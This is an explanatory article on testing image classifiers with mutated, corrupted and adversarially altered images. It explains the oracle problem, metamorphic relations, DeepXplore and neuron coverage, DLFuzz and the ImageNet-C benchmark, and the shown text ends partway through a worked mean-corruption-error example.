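# Testing Computer Vision Models with Mutated and Adversarial Images, and the Limits of These Methods

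## What it means to test a classifier with altered images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following a programmer's rules. To find out where a classifier fails, software engineers use test generators, programs that alter existing images or synthesise new ones until the classifier under test gives a wrong answer. This is attractive because computers can make images far more cheaply than people can collect and label them. A persistent problem is that an artificial image can be so bad that no label would be correct.

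### What a held-out test set leaves open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, a batch of labelled images that they don't use for training. If these are a random sample of the images the model will later classify, the error rate on the test set estimates the model's future error rate. With 10,000 images, chance alone moves this estimate by only about one percentage point.

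Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two widely used benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has web photographs in a thousand. They used the same sources and procedure as the originals. Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, so it is unlikely that developers had merely tuned them to the old images. Measured accuracy depends partly on how the test photographs are selected. Recht and colleagues attributed the loss to slightly harder photographs, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by including only the easiest candidates.

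Two models with the same score may also behave quite differently on other images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in random seed. On ImageNet's ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted how well it would handle the pixelated ones. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine which of many equally accurate models the training procedure will produce. The differences between these models appear only on inputs unlike the held-out test images, which is the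 reason to test with altered images.

The labels used to test a classifier can also be wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined the ImageNet validation images, which serve in practice as its test set, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images have more than one correct label, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the thousand classes. Label errors are especially common among the images that models misclassify, which are the ones a tester examines. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, identified 1,892 images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict in the new annotations, 61% had a wrong label. When a model disagrees with a label, a person has to look at the image to determine which is wrong.

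### A program that never declines

Ordinary software can reject invalid input, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car. This comparison comes from *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022). The classifier always names an animal because its last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each class and no number for "none of these". The program then reports the class with the largest number.

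A classifier can give a high confidence score to an image that belongs to none of its classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that look like television static, and a digit classifier labelled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained digit networks with the fooling images as a separate class, but the same procedure still produced new ones after many rounds. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe a similar problem with objects that are outside the known classes but so close to them that a classifier accepts them with high confidence.

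Another remedy is to let the model abstain when it is unsure. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) includes tests of abstaining classifiers on increasingly corrupted images. As the corruption increased, abstention became less effective at separating easy inputs from hard ones, and the models became "over-confidently wrong". So a tester cannot rely on the classifier to reject images that the generator has ruined, because it labels them like any others and the results look the same as real failures.

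### The oracle problem and the usual way round it

In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester if an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a human has to do this. A held-out image's label serves as its oracle, but a newly generated image has no label. People could label each new image, but that soon defeats the purpose of generating images by the thousand. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the same problem with language models, where real confidence may require tests on millions of inputs and hiring enough annotators is often not feasible.

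The usual way round this comes from an idea that Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed for software in general. A tester who does not know the right output for one input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Nobody needs to work out the square of 7,318 to know that −7,318 must have the same square. A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned control policies, gives the general form, here with x′ for the second input:

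r_i(x, x′) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(x′))

If the inputs x and x′ stand in the relation r_i, then the outputs of the program P must stand in the relation r_o. For an image classifier, r_i is usually "x′ is x after a small change" and r_o is "the two labels are the same". The tester takes a seed image whose known label the classifier predicts correctly, makes the change, and counts a failure if the predicted label changes. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same method to image search, where the top results for an altered query should still belong to the category of the original.

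A single relation can test any number of images without new labels, but it is a weaker check than a label. *Gimitest* notes that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a classifier that labelled every image a 5 would never violate this relation. A violation also indicates a fault only if the relation should have held for that pair of inputs. Terragni's group checked 937 apparent failures of language models by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. Some of the false alarms came from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the text, and altering an image can similarly change its correct label.

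The labels of seed images can also cause problems. Requiring the classifier to get the seed right removes many mislabelled seeds, because such a seed passes only if the classifier gives the same wrong label. But this rule does not address images with several correct labels. For example, Volkov and colleagues annotated one ImageNet photograph, officially labelled "computer mouse", as also showing a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. If darkening the image slightly changed the classifier's answer from "computer mouse" to "desk", a test generator would record a failure even though both answers are correct.

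### One 5, three ways

A classifier correctly labels a handwritten 5 from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits on which most of these tools were first tested. A test generator then makes three altered versions of the image, and the classifier labels all three as 6.

The generator logs "expected 5, got 6" for all three versions. In the first, the pen stroke is a little thicker and leans to one side, but the gap at the lower left, which separates a 5 from a 6, is still open. Anyone would read a 5, so the classifier is wrong. In the second, a few bright pixels have closed the gap. People now read a 6, so the classifier is right and the expected label is no longer correct. The third has broken up into specks that nobody can read, so there is no correct answer.

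| Version of the 5 | What people read | Valid | Label-preserving | True failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker, leaning stroke | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gap closed | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Broken into specks | nothing | no | no | no |

An image is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, a definition that Riccio and Tonella drew up for a study with human assessors. A change is label-preserving if people still give the image its original label afterwards. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, sort misclassified digits into the same three groups. The distinction also has a compact formal version. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, posit a labelling oracle O that assigns every possible image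 either to one of the classes or to a "garbage class", written ⊥. With f for the classifier, y for the seed's label and x′ for the altered image:

- x′ is valid if O(x′) ≠ ⊥
- the change is label-preserving if O(x′) = y
- x′ is a true failure if O(x′) = y and f(x′) ≠ y

In practice O is a panel of people, and the choice of questions matters. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports a small study in which seven participants said whether a generated image showed the true class, the model's prediction, both or neither. "Both" covers pictures like the mouse on the desk, for which the table above has no row. An automatic detector that checks for the original object agreed with the participants on 521 of 699 images. It rejected 99 images that did contain the object and passed 79 that did not, so a tester who replaced the panel with the detector would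 miss some true failures and count some false ones.

Most generators instead keep the change within a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the pixels may change, and assume that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues tried to break that assumption with changes that fit the budget but alter what people see. One of their images turns a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They made 100 images for each kind of budget and counted a success when more than 70% of a human panel agreed on a new label. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), their automatic method succeeded on 21% of images. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%.

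Those are worst cases, because Tramèr and colleagues were trying to change the image's true label and most test generators are not. Still, a program that searches for images the classifier will call a 6 can succeed simply by drawing a real 6. A better measure of distance is not an easy fix. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a measure always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, it is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

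Realism is separate from validity and label preservation. A realistic image looks as if it came from the setting where the classifier will work. If the first version of the 5 had a chequered grey background, everybody would still read it as a 5, but no scan of handwriting looks like that, so the image would be valid and label-preserving but unrealistic. A genuine scan of hasty handwriting can be realistic but unreadable. The second version of the 5, with its gap closed, may look like an ordinary 6, which would make it realistic but not label-preserving. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports separate scores for label preservation, realism, and the share of images on which assessors were unsure. Papers differ on what counts as valid, so their figures for "valid" images may not be comparable. *HyperNet-Adaptation* calls cartoon-like images arguably invalid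 even when the object is identifiable, while Riccio and Tonella allow that a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

How much realism matters depends on what the tester wants to learn. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and measured how their performance changed on X-rays from another. They then tried to predict that change using only altered images. Predictions based on images from a generative model that imitated the other scanner had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change. The best of five simple distortions, sharpening, reached only 0.30, and on one of the two scanners all five understated the loss in performance. On mammograms, the generated images captured the direction of the change far better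 than its size. If a classifier misreads a brightened X-ray that a radiologist would read as before, that is still a true failure, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform at another hospital.

### What a test generator can change

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey values, so there are roughly 10^1888 possible images. Almost all of them look like static, and very few are readable digits. How likely a generator is to keep a digit readable depends heavily on what it changes.

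The simplest method is to change the pixels directly, by adding noise, shifting the brightness or covering a patch. This works on any image, and the result usually stays close to the seed image, which helps preserve its label. Because it stays so close, this method never turns one person's handwritten 5 into a 5 in another person's handwriting. Some of the corruptions would also rarely occur outside a laboratory.

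A generator can instead change the parameters of a drawing or a simulator. It might store the 5 as a curve with a few control points, move one of them, and turn the curve back into pixels. The stroke bends, but the background stays black because the description can't represent a grey one. For a driving system, the parameters might be the bends of a simulated road. Somebody has to write such a description first, and Riccio and Tonella found none that worked for complex photographs.

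The remaining option is to change a latent vector, the compact list of numbers from which a generative model builds an image. A small change in this latent space can alter the slant, style or colour of the whole image. This moves the image much further from the seed than pixel noise does, and can change its class. Results also depend on how well the generative model learned its subject.

Generators also differ in how much of the classifier under test they can use. A white-box generator has access to the classifier's inner workings, such as the activations of single neurons. A black-box generator uses only the images and the classifier's outputs, often the softmax scores. It can therefore test a system whose owner keeps the network secret, but if the system returns only a label, the generator has no score for measuring its progress.

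One kind of generative model that produces latent vectors is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, with some randomness, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training penalises poor reconstructions and latent values that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution, so neighbouring vectors decode to similar images. Because a VAE has an encoder, a tester can start with a real, labelled image such as the 5, encode it, change the vector slightly, and decode the result.

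A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two competing networks. The generator turns random vectors into images, the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. GANs often produce more realistic images than VAEs but are harder to train, and some end up producing only a few kinds of image. In the testing set-up of Maryam and colleagues, a GAN starts from a random vector and a requested label. The "known" label of the resulting seed image is only the requested label, and it is possible that nobody has looked at the image.

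Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that adds noise to real images over many steps until the noise swamps them. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides this process, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Diffusion models are more stable to train than GANs and can produce highly realistic pictures, but they need more computing power. The expected label comes from the prompt, so it has the same weakness as a label requested from a GAN.

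### Search also mutates

Writers on testing sometimes set "mutation-based" methods against "search-based" ones, as if a tool had to be one or the other. Search-based testing means that an optimiser picks the next inputs by their scores, and the commonest optimiser, the genetic algorithm, mutates at every turn. The version that Maryam and colleagues use begins with a population of slightly altered copies of the seed's latent vector. A generative model turns each vector into an image, the classifier labels it, and a fitness function reduces the outcome to one number:

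fitness(x) = score of the expected class − highest score of any other class

If the classifier gives 0.80 to "5" and 0.15 to "6", the fitness is 0.65. Lower values are better, and a value below zero means a misclassification. The program keeps the vectors with the lowest values (selection). It cuts pairs of them at a random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other (crossover), then adds random noise to the offspring (mutation). It repeats these steps until a value falls below zero or it reaches the round limit. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the noise. It also clips the vectors to the range that occurred during the generative model's training, to guard against unrealistic images.

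Without selection, the method is plain random mutation, in which every altered image stands alone and the tester keeps whichever ones fail. It is therefore useful to ask what a generator changes and which score, if any, decides which images survive. Nguyen and colleagues show that both matter a great deal. When they evolved images against an ImageNet classifier by mutating pixels directly, the median confidence across the thousand classes was still about 22% after 20,000 generations. They then mutated a small network that computes the colour of each pixel from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, and the images remained unrecognisable. But when people choose the parents instead of a classifier's score, as users of the website Picbreeder did, the same kind of encoding yields pictures that both people and networks recognise.

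The fitness formula above has no term for what a person sees, so all three versions of the 5 could score −0.3, and the search would return whichever it reached first.

### Mutating the network instead of the image

In software engineering, "mutation" has an older meaning, which is planting small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, describe how this applies to neural networks. Model-level mutation alters a trained network directly, for instance by adding noise to its weights or blocking a neuron. Source-level mutation alters the training code or data and trains a new network from the result. The network produced by either method is called a mutant. A test image kills the mutant if the original network labels the image correctly and the mutant does not.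 A mutant survives if no test image kills it.

The resulting mutation score measures the quality of the test set. Ghanbari and Tavakkol adopt a formula that takes, for each mutant, the share of classes with at least one image that kills it, and averages these shares over all mutants. A test set that misses most of the planted damage would probably miss accidental damage too.

Chance makes it harder to count killed mutants, because two networks trained the same way differ even without a mutation, as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 did. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026) therefore treat killing as a probability. They train the original and the mutant several times and record how often an image distinguishes the two. This can take a long time. They cite more than 123 hours for the mutants of one small digit network, and roughly three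 weeks on a powerful server for another experiment with nearly 5,000 mutants.

Altered images are used to test the classifier, while altering the network tests the images themselves. A set of test images can get a perfect mutation score even if the classifier makes many mistakes, because an image that the original network gets wrong cannot kill any mutants. Testers combine the methods by generating new images to kill surviving mutants. Each new image needs a correct label before it can count as a kill, which brings back the oracle problem.

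## DeepXplore and the use of neuron coverage

One way to test a classifier on unlabelled images is to run several classifiers on the same image and look for disagreements. If an image has only one correct label and two networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Software engineers call this differential testing and had long used it on compilers and similar programs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The tool it introduced, also called DeepXplore, alters images until similar networks disagree about them, while trying to activate as many of their neurons as possible. The paper tracked those neurons with a new measure called neuron coverage, which started a long line of research. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on testing with measures of this kind.

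### The joint objective

DeepXplore needs at least two trained networks for the same task, and Pei and colleagues used three. The tool starts from a seed image to which all the networks give the same label, c. It picks one network at random, called F_j here, and changes the image x to increase this quantity:

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c. The sum keeps the other networks confident in the original label, and the subtracted term pushes F_j away from it. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test image has activated so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms.

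Suppose three networks each give the label "5" a score of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, the disagreement term of the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change in lighting lowers F_j's score to 0.2 and the other two scores to 0.8, the term rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and F_j has probably switched to another digit. Pei and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.1 in their main experiments on images, so a neuron whose output rises from 0 to 0.5 would add only 0.05 to the objective.

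The tool increases the objective by gradient ascent, in small steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, which shows how much the objective would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the image alone.
2. It modifies the gradient so that it describes a permitted kind of change.
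3. It multiplies the result by a step size and adds it to the image.
4. It runs all the networks on the new image. If F_j now disagrees with the others, the tool saves the image, records which neurons it activated and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it repeats the steps with the new image and another inactive neuron.

DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until coverage reaches the tester's target. It is a white-box method because it needs gradients and neuron outputs.

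### Three permitted changes

If DeepXplore applied the gradient unmodified, each pixel would change independently and the overall change would look like noise. Pei and colleagues wanted images that a camera could produce, so they allowed three kinds of change, each of which restricts the gradient differently.

To simulate lighting changes, DeepXplore averages the gradient over the whole image. It brightens every pixel by the same amount if the average is positive and darkens them all equally if it is negative. On an MNIST digit, this replaces 784 separate pixel changes with one uniform change.

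DeepXplore simulates an object blocking part of the lens by using only the gradient inside one small rectangle, which it can place anywhere in the image.

DeepXplore imitates dirt on the lens by blacking out several tiny squares, whose pixels it can only darken. If the average gradient in a square is positive, meaning that brightening the square would increase the objective, DeepXplore leaves it unchanged for that step.

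Pei and colleagues found that most rules of this kind are hard to build into the objective. Restricting the gradient is simpler. The seed image already satisfies the rule, so the final image will too if no step breaks it.

These rules limit the kind of change but not its size, and enough brightening turns any photograph white. DeepXplore can tolerate large, visible changes because it compares networks on the same image and doesn't assume that the seed's label still holds. But the image must still have a correct label. If two networks disagree about a completely white image, that isn't evidence of a fault in either. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and found many driving scenes that had turned completely white and still carried their original steering angles as labels.

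### The original experiments

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: classifying MNIST digits, classifying ImageNet photographs, steering a car from camera images, detecting malware in PF files, and detecting malware in Android apps. From 2,000 seed images, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each digit network, at least 1,969 for each ImageNet network, and at least 1,720 for each steering network. It ran on a laptop and took about a second per disagreement on average. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the image.

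These are counts of disagreements, so they include any images that had become unreadable; a later section covers how people rated images from DeepXplore. The counts also leave out every mistake that all three networks share. Networks do share mistakes, since a substantial minority of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, described in the previous section, had correct labels. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes would be rare because developers mostly train their networks independently. DeepXplore also has difficulty finding disagreements between nearly identical networks. When two copies of a small digit network were trained on sets that differed by a single image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

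Pei and colleagues also labelled 100 of the images by a majority vote of the networks, added them to the MNIST training set, and retrained the networks. This raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images.

### How to compute neuron coverage

Each neuron in a network outputs a number for each image. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one image in the test set. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that meet this condition. With N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test images and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on image x:

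NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the text makes clear that one image is enough.)

Here are invented outputs for a network of six neurons and two images, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Neuron | Output for a 5 | Output for a 1 | Activated at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | by both |
| n2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | by the 5 |
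| n3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | by the 1 |
| n4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no |
| n5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | by the 5 |
| n6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | no |

The image of the 5 alone activates three of the six neurons, which gives a coverage of 50%. The 1 activates two, but the 5 already activated n1, so the two images together reach 4/6, or 67%. Another 5 with the same outputs would not increase coverage. DeepXplore would next try to raise the output of n4 or n6.

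A coverage figure means little unless the threshold is reported with it. At a threshold of 0.25, the same two images cover all six neurons, but at 0.75 they cover only n1, or 17%. Coverage varies just as widely in real networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that wrong behaviour still occurs after coverage is complete. Pei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75, after rescaling outputs where layers had different ranges, and found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks.

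### DLFuzz: one network instead of several

A tester may not have several networks for the same task. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one, and compares its answers before and after a change to the input, which is the metamorphic relation from the previous section. The name comes from fuzzing, in which a tester runs software on a stream of altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program.

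DLFuzz also uses gradient ascent. Its objective adds the network's scores for the four most likely wrong labels, subtracts the score for the original label, and adds the weighted outputs of ten neurons chosen for activation. If an altered image raises coverage and remains very close to the seed, DLFuzz puts it in a queue and alters it again later. If the predicted label changes, DLFuzz records a failure. Guo and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the neurons, including the most often activated and the least often activated, and all four performed about equally well.

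Starting from 20 seed images per network, DLFuzz produced an average of 339% more failures than DeepXplore, with changes about 90% smaller. Part of the difference in failure counts arises because DeepXplore moves on to the next seed after one disagreement, while DLFuzz can collect several failures from the same seed. On one digit network, for example, DeepXplore got 20 images from its 20 seeds and DLFuzz got 47.

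Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of DLFuzz's images and found none whose content had changed. This is good evidence that the labels still held, although the researchers were judging their own tool's output. DLFuzz depends on the labels staying correct, so it has to keep its changes nearly invisible and can't test the strong shadows or dirty lenses that DeepXplore was built to imitate.

### The case for coverage

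The argument for neuron coverage is an analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. If a faulty line runs only for one rare input, the fault goes unnoticed until a test reaches that line. Pei and colleagues argued that a neuron that has never been active is likewise untested logic. Code coverage can't reveal such neurons, because every image passes through the same lines of code. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for each of the fifteen networks, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network and at most 1.5% in the ImageNet networks.

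Neuron coverage tends to be higher for a more varied test set, because images of different kinds share fewer active neurons. In a digit network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, compared with only 46 for two images of different digits.

Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times each. With the term, the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements, but the total change in pixel values between the images and their seeds was 7 to 30% larger. They interpreted this as a gain in diversity. It is weak evidence of one, because it measures how heavily the tool altered an image, not how much the test images differ from one another. The tool could change only the lighting in this experiment, so the larger changes probably made the images brighter or darker.

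An example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate the analogy also shows a gap in it. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, has one neuron for "red" and one for "nose", and mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Ordinary tests would probably miss this mistake because red noses are rare. But a photograph of a red car activates "red" and an ordinary face activates "nose", so both neurons count as covered after those two images, and a tester who wants more coverage has no reason to try the clown.

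Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, make the point more generally. Running a new line of code exercises a distinct piece of functionality, but the meaning of a network's activity may depend on the whole pattern of neuron outputs rather than on whether single neurons are on or off. Later coverage criteria count finer ranges of neuron output and groups of neurons. Some of them guide DeepHunter, a tool described in the next section.

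### The 2020 test of neuron coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether generating test images to raise neuron coverage makes the images better. They used eight networks: four for MNIST digits, two for the small CIFAR-10 pictures and two for steering. Each test set began with 100 images, spread evenly over the classes. They altered these with two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini–Wagner and PGD, which use gradients to find small pixel changes that cause errors. They also gave the attacks a term that rewards even activity across a layer's neurons, which raises coverage, and varied its weight from 0 to 100,000.

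This produced 2,095 test sets. For each one, they computed coverage at four thresholds, from 0 to 0.75, and compared it with three qualities a tester would want: how many failures the set exposes, how natural the images look and how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Each comparison gave 64 correlations, one for every combination of network, attack and threshold, although two measures of naturalness were computed on only four networks. They counted correlations of at least 0.7 as strong.

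| Quality | Measure | Strong positive correlations with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Failures exposed | share of altered images that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 |
| Naturalness | two automatic scores, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance | 1 of 64 |
| Even predictions | evenness of the predicted labels | 3 of 64 |

The results for failures were inconsistent. Under the same attack and threshold, the correlation was −0.23 for one fully connected digit network and 0.76 for another with a similar design. Overall, 52% of the correlations were negative and 36% positive. As the weight on the new term rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some loss was likely, because an optimiser that must also raise coverage has less freedom to cause errors. Still, a tester who adds a coverage target may find fewer failures.

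The Fréchet Inception Distance is the more informative of the two naturalness scores. It compares the statistics of a separate network's representations of the altered and original images, and a lower value means a closer match. In one pair of test sets, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the distance grew from 0.10 to 2.96, and the images with higher coverage were visibly more distorted. Higher coverage was not strongly correlated with a lower distance in any configuration. The evidence is weaker for PGD, where more than half of the correlations with naturalness were not statistically significant, and both scores are computed by software rather than assigned by people.

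The predictions were skewed because some digits activate more neurons than others. On the digit network that Harel-Canada and colleagues examined most closely, images of an 8 tend to activate the most neurons, and images of a 6 activate the fewest. They took 300 digits, 30 from each class, all of which the network labelled correctly, and altered them to raise their coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as 8. The easiest way to activate more neurons was to give every image some features of an 8, so raising coverage made the predictions less varied.

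They also question whether full coverage is a sensible goal. If one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture containing both objects covers both neurons, so a tester can reach full coverage without checking how the network handles a stop sign on an empty road. The coverage formula also doesn't require the picture to be readable, a problem that comes up again with DeepNaqqal, a detector of invalid images.

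### Later evidence and replies

Other researchers found similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 models and found little connection between coverage and resistance to attack. Using eight models and three datasets, Yan and colleagues found that higher coverage did not consistently go with better models. They also found that coverage-guided generators usually make larger and more visible changes to images than gradient-based attacks do, and compared the generators' images to inputs that violate a program's preconditions.

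When they retrained models on images from PGD, the models resisted PGD but still failed on coverage-guided images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work and confirmed this result, along with the finding that coverage-guided methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. Coverage-guided tools therefore do find failures that the attacks miss, but this may be due to the kinds of change they make, such as blur and rotation, rather than to coverage.

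Harel-Canada and colleagues did not claim that neuron coverage is useless, and some later researchers tried to fix it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that a neuron's output is continuous and that neurons work together, so counting single neurons as on or off loses too much information. It proposes a measure called NLC, based on how much the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together.

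Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a fault in that replacement, NLC. Suppose two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. If the tester adds two images with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, so the score falls even though the test set still contains the first two images. NLC avoids this by ignoring images that don't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. Shuffling the ImageNet test set changed the score by up to 10%. Adding an image can never lower the original neuron coverage, and the order of the images doesn't affect it.

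Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of failures. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass, and nobody takes this as an argument against code coverage. Their objection concerned the experiments behind NLC, but it partly applies to the 2020 study too. Coverage could still describe how varied a test set is, even if its correlation with failures is low. The low correlation is evidence against using coverage as a target for a generator, and the results on naturalness and skewed predictions are more direct evidence against it.

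In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage criteria on language models and found that most tracked the diversity of a test set reasonably well. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, and using coverage to guide testing increased the yield of adversarial inputs by less than 5%.

Few experiments on vision models have isolated the effect of coverage guidance. In Guo and colleagues' survey of 89 papers, 36 studies of test generators reported how many images or failures their tool produced, but only eight examined what the coverage guidance itself contributed.

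## ImageNet-C and DeepHunter, fixed and guided distortions

Blur, noise, poor lighting and bad weather degrade real photographs, and a short program can imitate all of them. Testers use these distortions in two ways. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies a fixed list of distortions, at fixed strengths, to every image in a test set and reports how often the classifier is wrong. The fuzzing tool DeepHunter applies distortions at random, keeps the altered images that produce new activity inside the network, and alters those again.

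### The fixed list

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 15 types of corruption:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (as in low light), shot (from the discrete nature of light), impulse (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
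| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

The quantity that Hendrycks and Dietterich want to estimate is an average:

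corruption robustness = E_{c∼C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]

Here C is the set of corruptions, c(x) is the image x after corruption c, and y is the label of x. The formula gives the probability that the classifier f labels a corrupted image correctly, averaged over the corruptions. An adversarial attack instead measures the worst case, by searching for the small change that most reduces a particular classifier's accuracy.

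The ImageNet-C rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, so a network trained on the 15 could score well and still fail on other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each category.

ImageNet-C gives every altered image the label of its original, but that label is doubtful at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study how models represent images, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. Almost every classifier will mislabel an image that nobody can recognise, so part of the error rate at that severity comes from the images rather than the classifier.

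### Calculating the mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With E_{s,c} for the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_{s,c} for AlexNet's, the corruption error is:

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + … + A_{5,c})

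The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Here is a version with only two corruptions and invented error rates, in percent:

| Corruption | Network | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | AlexNet | 60 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 375 |
| Fog | New network | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 225 |
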